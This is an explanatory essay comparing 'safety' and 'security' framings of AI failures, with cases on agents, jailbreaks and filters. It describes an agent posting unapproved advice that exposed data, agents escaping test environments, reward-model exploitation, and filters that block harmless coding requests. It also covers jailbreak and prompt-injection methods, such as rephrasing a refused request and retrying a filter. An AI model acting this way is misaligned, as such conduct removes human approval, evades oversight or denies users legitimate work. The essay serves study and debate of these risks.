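# How calling an AI failure a security issue or a safety issue changes who handles it

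## What do "safety" and "security" mean when an AI system fails?

An AI system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable harm to people or the world, whether or not anyone intended the harm. It is secure if the system, its data and its rules are protected against people or programs that try to break them. Many AI failures (cases in which an AI system does something harmful or forbidden) are failures of both safety and security. The word people choose may affect which team responds, which tests it runs, whom it blames and which authority it has to tell.

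An incident at Meta shows how safety and security overlap. In March 2026 an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer gave it to an in-house AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as write text. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. An employee followed the answer, which was flawed, and for about two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they weren't authorized to access. Meta rated the event "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, and said that "no user data was mishandled".

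A security team could clearly claim this case, because the data became available to people who weren't allowed to read it. A safety team could claim it too, because none of the press accounts mentions an attacker. They describe an agent that acted without permission and gave bad advice, and a person who trusted it. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, recorded the same two-hour event as an AI incident. The entry's title, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), fits both readings.

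### Safety as engineers use the word

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish a guide for people who draft product standards. The guide, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A risk is tolerable if society, with its current values, accepts it in the given context. A safe product can therefore still hurt someone. The guide discourages using "safety" as a label, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because buyers may take the word as a promise that nothing will go wrong.

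To apply this definition, designers identify the likely users, list the hazards, estimate the risk and reduce it until it is tolerable. They repeat the process when better technology makes a lower risk affordable. They also have to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. This clause matters for chatbots because people predictably try to coax forbidden answers out of them. On a plain reading, a developer should design for this whether or not those people mean any harm. But the guide's examples of predictable users are children, elderly people and people with disabilities, so it is debatable how far the clause covers deliberate abuse.

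In *Safety-III*, Nancy Leveson (2026), an engineer at MIT, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, where the people with a stake in the system decide which losses count. She shows that safety depends on the surroundings with the example of a gun, which someone can fire safely in an empty desert by pointing it away from themselves, but not in a crowded shopping mall, even though it works just as reliably there. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she wrote in an earlier book, which *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes. If that is right, nobody can establish the safety of an AI model by testing the model alone. The Meta agent's bad advice would have done little damage on a forum whose readers checked it first, or in a company where one employee's mistake could not expose so much data.

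### Security as computer scientists use the word

Computer scientists usually split security into three properties. Confidentiality means that only legitimate users can read information, integrity means that only they can create or change it, and availability means that they can access it. In *Definitions*, a set of university lecture slides, Sans calls a program safe if it gives reasonable outputs for reasonable inputs, and secure if it gives reasonable outputs even for unreasonable inputs. An attacker chooses the unreasonable inputs.

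Because security involves an attacker, it uses the terms "vulnerability" and "threat model". A vulnerability is a specific weakness that an attacker can exploit and an owner can fix. A threat model is a stated assumption about who or what may cause harm, with what means and what access. Both are hard to apply to AI systems. In June 2026, attackers were talking Meta's customer support chatbot into giving them other people's accounts. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, thought that Meta had probably blocked that trick but that many others remained, which "cannot be blocked as a class". Such a weakness is hard to call a vulnerability in the usual sense because the owner has no single thing to fix. On threat models, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent in the March incident needed no privileged access, only a human who trusted its output. He thought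 most organisations do not plan for that.

Another, more formal definition of security does not require an attacker. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) takes it from a textbook by the computer scientist Matt Bishop. A security policy divides the possible states of a system into authorised and unauthorised ones. A breach is any entry into an unauthorised state, and a security mechanism is whatever enforces the policy. By this definition, Meta had a breach as soon as engineers who weren't authorised to see the data could open it.

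Each word has more than one meaning within its own field, and the meanings vary even more across fields. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared how the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications define the two terms and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Some languages barely separate them. The French title of the ISO/IEC guide, for example, translates "safety" as *sécurité*. Within AI, "safety" is the looser word. The experts in Axios' February 2025 article *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks and data breaches, but they disagreed about safety. Some meant only that a system works reliably, as when a self-driving car stops at a red light, while others included deepfakes and biased decisions.

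### Three tests for telling them apart

People who want a firm boundary between safety and security mostly distinguish them by the intent behind the failure, the direction of the harm, or the standard they use to judge the failure.

Intent is the most common way to distinguish safety from security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses it to define both terms. It defines AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, so as to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under this definition, a security problem requires an asset worth protecting, an adversary and a vulnerability that the adversary can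 exploit.

Their best argument for the test is an example about sending messages. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short value that anyone can compute from the message by a public formula. Bob receives some message *m′* and checks whether CRC(*m′*) = *S*. If noise has garbled the text, the two will almost certainly differ. But if Eve alters the message on purpose, she can attach a new checksum computed for her version, and Bob will notice nothing. Against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Noise and Eve may do identical damage to the message, but they require different defences because only Eve can react to the defence.

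The direction test sorts AI failures by who or what is harmed. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses it as part of a broader comparison, in which safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the outside world and security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. By this test, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is a safety failure, while someone poisoning training data is a security failure.

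Qi and colleagues apply the distinction to a dispute about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. Critics of jailbreak research point out that a jailbroken model's bomb-making instructions tend to be naive and impractical, so they pose little practical danger. A security researcher can accept this and still object that someone broke a guardrail that was supposed to hold. As of 2024, the dispute was partly about whether to judge a jailbreak by the danger of the output or by the failure of the guardrail. More capable models weaken the critics' argument because their answers are less likely to be useless.

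Singhal proposes the reference test, which separates safety from security by the standard each is measured against. Safety is measured against the level of risk that society will tolerate, and security against a policy that the system's owner writes. He applies the test to frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link dangerous capabilities in their models to required safeguards (filters, refusals, monitoring and other measures that limit harmful use or behaviour). He argues that these frameworks are security documents, whatever their titles, because the developer both sets the thresholds and judges whether the model stays within them.

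The argument has some force, but safety and security differ less sharply than he needs them to. If Leveson is right that stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable, then the owner, as a stakeholder, has a say in safety too. Society also has a say in security, because privacy law dictates part of a company's access policy.

### How one kind of failure leads to the other

Whichever test is used, a safety failure can cause a security failure, and vice versa. Lin and colleagues describe both cases. An attacker who takes control of a self-driving car has breached its security, and the resulting crash is a safety failure. A model that accepts the text it reads too readily has a safety flaw, which an attacker can use to extract private information. Patching one weakness may also open another. Safety and security can also conflict. An open, inspectable model is easier to debug, but it is also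 easier to study for weak points, and training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Misalignment is when a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, without an outside attacker. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text, for example in a web page or an email, that makes a model act against the person using it. Lin and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for cases where a user forces a model past its own filters, but this is better called a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker rather than the victim.

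Their chains also show a limit of the intent test. The test classifies the break-in to the hijacked car as a security issue, but it doesn't settle who should have made sure that the car would stop if it received false commands.

### Five failures, sorted three ways

The table applies each test to five failures. "Weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who has a copy of them has the model.

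| Failure | Intent: accident or attack? | Direction: harm from the system or to it? | Reference: society's tolerance or the owner's policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring model gives one group of applicants unfairly low scores | Safety: nobody attacked | Safety: applicants suffer | Safety: the scores may break none of the owner's rules |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot for weapons advice | Security: the user beat the safeguards on purpose | Either: outward if the advice works, inward if the guardrail is what matters | Security for the broken rule; safety too if the advice adds real danger |
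| A prompt injection makes an assistant leak its user's email | Security: a third party planted the text | Either: it depends on whether the mailbox counts as part of the system | Security: the mail went out against the owner's rules |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Security: theft is deliberate | Security: the developer loses an asset | Security: the thief broke the access policy |
| An agent breaks out of its test environment unprompted | Safety: no person attacked | Either: inward against the developer's controls, outward if it reaches other people's machines | Security: the agent entered a state its owner had ruled out |

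The three tests agree on only two rows of the table, the hiring score and the stolen weights. Lin and colleagues would sort all five rows by the intent column, putting bias and misalignment under safety and the rest under security. But intent isn't always clear. Qi and colleagues concede that casual users sometimes feed a model hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and that the model may misbehave just as badly as it would for a criminal. A team that receives a transcript of a jailbreak usually can't tell which kind of user wrote it.

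The leaked email is hard to classify because people can draw the system's boundary in different places. A security engineer will probably count the mailbox as part of what needs protecting. Someone who treats the assistant as the system and its user as a bystander will see a safety failure, because the system harmed someone outside it. The ISO/IEC definition makes the safety reading harder to support, because its list of harms covers health, property and the environment but not privacy.

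Leveson (2020) argues that disputes of this kind have no right answer because definitions are man-made, and that definitions should be judged by whether they help people solve the problem. She prefers a single definition that covers both safety and security. With that definition, a company would no longer have to sort failures into two categories, but it would still have to decide whom to call first.

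The tests differ most on the runaway agent. Singhal describes his distinctions as consistent with the intent test, but here they conflict. There is no human adversary, so the intent test makes this an accident, yet the agent has crossed a boundary that its owner set, which Singhal counts as a security issue. The two would agree if the agent itself were treated as the adversary, a kind of insider. Lin and colleagues do list malicious insiders among the possible attackers, but their examples of adversaries are people and organisations, and they classify misaligned objectives as a safety issue.

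The answer also depends on whose system is in question. If the agent gets into another company's server, the agent's developer has a model that did something nobody requested, while the other company has an intrusion. For that company, direction and reference both point to security, because its own machines were damaged and its own policy was violated. Such cases have already happened. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that by August 2026 all three companies had admitted to agents that went rogue.

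## How did two research communities come to study the same failures?

Engineers separated safety from security long before anyone applied the words to AI. Paul wrote in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* (2015) that safety engineering "traditionally leaves out malevolent behaviour". Safety engineers looked for ways a plant or an aircraft could fail by accident, while other people worried about saboteurs. Computer scientists inherited the division. By the early 1990s, the people who built critical computer systems came from several traditions, including fault-tolerant computing, hazard analysis and security, and they disagreed about which properties those systems should have.

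In 1992 Burns, McDermid and Dobson wrote about the relation between the terms "safety" and "security". Qi and colleagues cite their work to support the point that the two interact, for example when a security failure leads to a safety failure.

Institutions nevertheless kept the fields apart. Governments negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and Qi and colleagues report that the two fields then developed different laws and different rules for sharing information. In the UK, according to Menon and Vidalis, safety and cybersecurity specialists work under very different rules. Safety specialists follow a principle called ALARP, which requires a system's owner to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" and leaves some flexibility in how to do it.

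Paul says this changed because of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. Standards bodies began to revise their safety standards or write new ones for cybersecurity. *Impact of security on safety*, by Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, advises engineers that they can no longer assume a safety system is immune from malware. AI research followed much the same course in under ten years, with two communities that started separately and ended up working on the same problems.

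### Accidents first, attackers five years later

Security researchers began attacking machine learning in the 2000s, when spam filters were an obvious target. Barreno and colleagues had published a journal article on the security of machine learning by 2010. By the mid-2010s, attackers could poison a model's training data or fool a trained model with an "adversarial example". To make one, the attacker takes an input *x* that a model *f* classifies correctly and looks for a change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*), keeping the size of the change within a limit, ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*. If the input is a picture and the limit is low enough, a person may see no difference between the original and the altered version.

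AI safety began as a separate line of work. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to give machine learning researchers safety problems they could run experiments on, and they limited themselves to accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". They explained their five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
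- It covers up a mess so that it can no longer see any mess, and collects its reward.
- It can't ask people often enough which objects are rubbish.
- It tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- It uses methods in an office that it learned on a factory floor.

Nobody attacks the robot in any of these examples. Near the end, the paper lists security among related topics such as privacy, fairness and abuse, posing the question "What can a malicious adversary do to a ML system?" A footnote classes fooling a face recognition system as a security issue, because the criminal is attacking a legitimate system, and training a "smart hacker" program to break into a website as abuse. The footnote doesn't cover a program that breaks into a website with no criminal behind it. Under the paper's definition, that would be an accident if the program's designers hadn't intended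 it.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the list five years later. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. The 2021 paper defined the field by its aim of making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and rare risks. That definition doesn't mention intent, and the paper discusses attackers throughout. It lists adversarial examples under "robustness", along with oddities such as a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down. It lists backdoors under "monitoring", with the example of an attacker who plants a few poisoned examples in the training data so that the face recognition system at an entrance later admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. Ordinary hacking comes under "systemic safety", because someone who breaks into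 the surrounding software may be able to take control of an autonomous system.

They include attackers partly because a system that withstands the worst an adversary can do may also cope better with rare accidents. Their more interesting argument is about systems that nobody attacks. Suppose developers train one network to score how good an outcome is, and then train an agent to get the highest score it can. The agent has an incentive to find inputs that the network scores wrongly. Those inputs resemble adversarial examples, although no human chose them, so a developer who wants to prevent such accidents needs the defences that security researchers work on.

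I have no good mathematical objection to this, because an error in the scoring network is the same error whether a criminal or a training process finds it.

  The practical difference remains, because a criminal has options that a training process lacks, such as stealing a password.

### Safety as a branch of security

Other researchers started from security and treated safety as part of it. In 2016, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a definition that Scott and Yampolskiy repeat in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019). Under this definition, cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to "make sure zero attacks succeed in bypassing the safety mechanisms", which makes safety an extreme subset of cybersecurity. Requiring zero successful attacks makes sense if a single escape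 by a superintelligent system could be irreversible. But nobody can meet that requirement if no system is 100% secure, a claim Yampolskiy calls the Fundamental Theorem of Security.

The definition also fits poorly with the failures in the 2019 paper. Scott and Yampolskiy sort them by agency into accidental, negligent, intentional and malicious, and many involve no attack. In one case they class as negligent, a robot at a car plant that should have picked up a component seized a man and killed him. Calling this a cybersecurity failure stretches the term. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) cite Yampolskiy's more modest and more defensible claim that a safety mechanism isn't safe if it wasn't designed to resist malevolent people.

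In 2023 Thacker proposed an even broader scheme from the security side. *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* uses "AI security" as the term for everything, including alignment ("Prevent AI from killing us") and safety, which for him means stopping a model from saying harmful things, such as racist remarks or instructions for bombs. He adds three new categories for the work that most security engineers would recognise as theirs: securing applications built on AI, securing the models themselves against theft and poisoned data, and securing the open-source projects around them. He wants clearer terms because people can't find the right course, job advert or online community if they don't know what its name covers.

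By 2023, some authors treated security as separate from safety, some as part of it, and others as a broader category that included it. Gao and colleagues, who study how software developers deal with faulty AI components, avoided the problem by using the term "AI failures" for both accidents and deliberate exploits.

### What funders would pay for

A funding body needs stricter definitions than researchers do because it has to say which proposals it will accept. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) call for proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) explicitly excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", as Qi and colleagues point out. NSF issued the call with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, and NSF later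 announced awards of $10.9 million.

The programme followed the older engineering idea of safety. Michael Littman, an NSF division director, told Federal News Network that the question was how to build software that stays safe as it adapts to new data, and the programme wanted to borrow principles from bridges and airplanes. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the motivation was that autonomous systems must be robust to unexpected situations and must be monitored for unsafe behaviour.

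NSF left out defences against adversarial attacks on AI systems, but the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, was meanwhile paying for them through its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD).

The label had a direct effect here, because a group that studied attacks on vision systems couldn't get the NSF money by calling its work safety. It is harder to say whether the exclusion held back any research. NSF may have left adversaries out because others already funded that work, in which case the rule mostly sent applicants to other funders. The exclusion didn't reflect a consensus among safety researchers. Hendrycks had fellowships from both NSF and Open Philanthropy when he co-wrote the 2021 list that counted attacks as a safety problem.

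### Chatbots gave both fields the same object

In 2021 the organisers of a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, still described safety and security researchers as different communities and called on them to collaborate. Chatbots soon became a reason for the two communities to work together.

An early case was Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that learned from Twitter users and began posting racist messages within hours. Scott and Yampolskiy class the failure as an accident, which in their scheme means nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Qi and colleagues put it in a grey area between accident and attack, because casual users had provoked the messages.

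After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many more people had access to a chatbot trained to refuse certain requests. Developers first trained such models on examples of good answers, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further on human judgments of which answers are better. They also added filters to catch harmful inputs and outputs. All of this was safety work, and it reduced the harm that models did by accident. But users began deliberately trying to get past the refusals.

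By 2023 security researchers were publishing jailbreaks of these models. Some wrote them by hand, while others used the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output, to find text that made a forbidden answer more likely. Researchers had used the same approach to make adversarial examples for image classifiers. The filters had the same weakness. Security researchers were therefore now testing safety training, and safety researchers needed to know the results.

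Qi and colleagues think a safety measure can prevent a lot of accidental harm and still fail against a determined attacker, so people who concluded from the jailbreaks that safety training was worthless were confusing two questions. They cite a 2019 study of image classifiers by Hendrycks and Dietterich, in which a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made the classifier considerably more robust to common image corruptions. The argument is sound for accidental harm, but it is less reassuring where the main danger comes from people trying to cause harm, since they will look for a jailbreak.

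### How far the word "safety" has stretched

AI safety has expanded to include attackers, among several other concerns. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the word "safety" has undergone "concept creep", psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant deliberate, repeated aggression by children against less powerful children. The concept then widened vertically to milder behaviour, such as unintentional or one-off acts, and horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or intimidating someone online.

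Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering definition, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. They find horizontal creep in two places. One is systemic injustice, such as biased hiring or damage to democracy, which the UK government's discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit included. The other is existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI might wipe out humanity or permanently take away people's control over their future. The vertical creep mainly concerns mental health. Engineers traditionally counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as harm, whereas some AI researchers now want safety tests to cover users' emotional wellbeing in general.

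They see benefits in a wider concept of safety. People who assess a system against a longer list of harms are less likely to miss one. A wider concept may also improve safety cases, because if "safe" can refer to many different harms, a developer has to state which ones the case covers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry began using them more than sixty years ago.

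Broadening the meaning of "safety" has drawbacks, including a loss of focus. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to handle discrimination and layoffs too. Other researchers object to including existential risk, and some don't want to be associated with the movements that promote concern about it. Fearnley and Habli also warn of "safetywashing", in which a company presents general improvements in its model's abilities as progress on safety. They take no position on whether the broader meaning is good or bad overall.

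Their evidence is selected quotations and documents, which show that people use the word in these wider senses but not how often. Some of what they call creep may be a difference between two groups, since the engineers who write standards for machinery can keep using the old definition while AI researchers use another.

Fearnley and Habli leave attacks out of their list of additions, although traditional safety engineers left attackers out too. They mention adversarial attacks at the start, as an ordinary topic in AI safety. They probably leave attacks off the list because they track kinds of harm, and a car that crashes because of a hacker injures people in the same way as one that crashes because of a bug. Considering attackers widened the range of causes instead. For a company deciding which team should respond, this wider range of causes may matter more than whether "harm" includes sadness.

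The meaning of "security" has also broadened. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that "AI security" can refer either to protecting AI systems from cyber threats or to the consequences of advanced AI for national security. It ranks a shared vocabulary ninth in cost-effectiveness among its priorities. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that developers who borrow established safety and security terms without the rigour behind them may give people a false sense of assurance.

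### How separate are the communities?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, the field concerned with matters such as fairness and discrimination, using a network of co-authors from 6,442 papers. In that network, 83.1% of the links join two people from the same field, a measure called homophily. If the two groups were the same size and people paired up at random, the figure would be about 50%. Random pairing would produce a higher figure if the groups were very unequal in size, so homophily alone can exaggerate a division.

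A second measure in the same study avoids some of this by counting steps through the network. If *d*(S,E) is the average number of co-author links between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, the separation is

Δ = *d*(S,E) − ½[*d*(S,S) + *d*(E,E)].

A positive Δ means that a researcher needs more steps to reach someone in the other field than someone in their own.

Two other studies looked at what the papers say and where they appear. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorted safety and ethics papers by how they engage with the other field and classed 95.4% as disengaged. When papers did refer to the other field, ethics papers were more likely to attack it. 5.5% of ethics papers did so outright, compared with 0.9% of safety papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the accepted conference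 papers it counted. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream venues, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics venues.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of safety and security, but their topics now appear to overlap. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of the safety literature, found "adversarial" and "attack" among the most prominent terms in titles and abstracts. Security conferences also publish safety work. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of flaws in research on language models and security, examined 72 papers from such venues and classified 14 as "generative AI safety".

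Researchers can work on the same topics without reading or citing each other. A security researcher could publish jailbreaks for years without opening a paper on alignment. To find out how connected the two communities are, someone would have to repeat the co-author or citation analysis with security as one of the groups. They would first have to decide which group each jailbreak paper belongs to, and that choice could change the result.

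Research in Chinese might offer another way to test whether the words themselves keep the two communities apart. Chinese uses one term, *anquan*, for both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes reserving *anquan* for safety and translating security as *anbao*, a word for the protection of people and premises. If the two English words help maintain the division, authors writing in Chinese should cite the other community's work more often than authors writing in English do.

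## How does each label change the assumed cause and the tests?

Safety and security researchers tend to assume different causes of failure and run different tests, even when they study the same system. Suppose a face recognition system at an office entrance lets in a stranger. Engineers who treat this as a safety problem will probably look for an accidental cause, such as poor light that the training pictures didn't cover, and measure how often the system makes the mistake. Engineers who treat it as a security problem will ask whether someone tampered with the training data, and search for other faces or accessories that open the door.

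Qi and colleagues compare what the two fields protect, which threats they assume, how they frame the problem, and how governments and courts treat it.

Safety work starts from possible harm to the outside world, so it often requires knowledge of the society in which people use the system. Security researchers often pick one property of the system to defend without first working out what damage its loss would cause. For an AI model, confidentiality covers the training data, which attackers can sometimes get the model to repeat word for word. Integrity covers the model's refusals, which a jailbreak defeats. Availability covers the model's speed, which an attacker can reduce by sending "sponge examples", inputs that use up as much energy and time as possible.

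Safety and security threat models differ in whether they assume someone intends the failure. Safety researchers mostly look for badly specified goals or conditions missing from the training data, while security researchers assume an adversary who keeps changing tactics. Their tests therefore have to measure different things.

### Failure rates and worst cases

If nobody is trying to cause a failure, past failures are a fair guide to future ones. A developer can take a large sample of ordinary use, count the failures and expect a similar rate next month, apart from rare events that the sample missed. In mathematical terms, the developer wants to keep the average loss low:

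minimise over *θ*: E<sub>*x*∼*D*</sub>[*L*(*θ*, *x*)]

Here *θ* stands for the model's settings, *x* for a situation drawn at random from ordinary use *D*, and *L* for the damage. Qi and colleagues point out that developers train chatbots to refuse in this way, by collecting prompts that users might send and reducing the probability of a bad answer to them.

An attacker doesn't draw situations at random, so the security problem has a different form:

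minimise over *θ*: max<sub>*a*∈*A*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *a*)

*A* is the set of things the attacker can do, and the defender has to reduce the damage from the worst of them.

Qi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fault that ordinary use triggers once in a million times. Over ten million uses, a developer should expect ten failures, which may be tolerable if each does little damage. But an attacker who knows how to trigger the fault can do it every time, so the one-in-a-million rate doesn't predict how many failures an attack will cause.

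An attacker who doesn't know a way past a filter can still succeed by trying repeatedly. Suppose the filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The probability that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the probability that at least one gets through is about 63%. After 69 attempts, the attacker already has a better than even chance of having succeeded. To bring the risk over 100 attempts down to 1%, the filter would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts.

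Real attempts are rarely independent. Someone who sends the same blocked message 100 times may fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a much better than 63% chance of success. The developer can close the account after five suspicious messages, which reduces the risk without improving the filter.

An attacker needs only one way past a defence, so for security researchers a single successful attack can largely discredit a defence that stops nearly everything else. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify text as AI-generated, show why this standard doesn't suit every purpose. They can identify a lot of text from people who aren't trying to hide its origin. But a capable attacker could, in theory, replace any watermarked document with an unmarked one that has the same meaning. Qi and colleagues think some policymakers expect watermarks that work well enough in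 ordinary use to work against attackers too.

### Rules and liability

Aviation, like the nuclear industry, has separate rules for safety and security. Safety rules cover aircraft standards and operating procedures, while security rules cover passenger screening, cockpit doors and air police. Safety rules may therefore not account for attackers. For example, US makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Legislation in 2022 made this a requirement.

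Qi and colleagues see a similar gap in AI developers' documents. They found "safety" 299 times in a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models. They found "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. The count is weak evidence by itself, because developers can use the word "safety" when they discuss attacks.

The assumed cause may also affect who pays for the harm. Writing in 2024, when the US law was still unsettled, Qi and colleagues said that a company could be liable if it released a model without guardrails and a failure caused harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user defeated the guardrails, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link to the company. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled standard for stopping such attacks. A developer therefore has some reason to describe a failure as an attack.

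### Is a harmless jailbreak a failure?

Under a strict security standard, a jailbreak counts as a failure even if the answer is useless or already public. A dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed how much can depend on whether people accept that standard. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against hacking. Amazon researchers got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Ma (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the order covered people outside the US and foreign nationals inside it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

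In its defence, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and many found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, read the Amazon paper and thought there had been no bypass. Fable 5 had refused to review code for security issues, but it helped when the researchers asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that defenders need to make such requests every day, and that removing the model's ability to fulfil them would make it worse at defence.

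Experiments also suggest that jailbreaks can produce poor answers. Bomb instructions are hard to grade, so in *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as maths and biology. All eight jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals in maths, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. An attacker would presumably choose a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

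After the Fable dispute, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that judges jailbreaks mainly by their consequences. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. If the gain over existing tools is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as "Informational", the lowest level. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same behaviour scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

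The best counterargument is that researchers need to know whether a guardrail works before anything dangerous depends on it. Similarly, a cryptographer can call a cipher broken even if the intercepted message was uninteresting. Qi and colleagues want researchers to study guardrails in isolation for much the same reason. The maths experiment also supports them, since Nikolić and colleagues used harmless questions to show that the refusals could fail.

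The Log4Shell example also shows a weakness in the severity scale. The score depends on what other tools can do, so a jailbreak's score falls as rival models get better at hacking, even though attackers have more help than before. This is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but less useful for deciding whether to trust the same kind of safeguard on the next model.

US officials seem to have worried about both the model's abilities and Anthropic's response. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (James, 2026) reported a concern that advanced hacking abilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them". It also reported a claim by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. A source close to the company denied any refusal in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export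 controls on latest AI models*. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, so outsiders couldn't tell how much weight officials gave to the vulnerabilities and how much to the failed safeguard.

Anthropic also said it had deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that mistakes would tend to fall within this "safety margin". In its view, the Amazon technique got into the margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities behind it, which would mean the margin worked as intended. How convincing this is depends on how thoroughly people searched for a way past the margin. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic reported 1,000 hours of internal and external testing that found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful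 behaviour.

Although Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so ordinary users did bear some of the burden Moussouris had warned about. The 63% calculation doesn't directly apply to this filter, because Anthropic says what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker.

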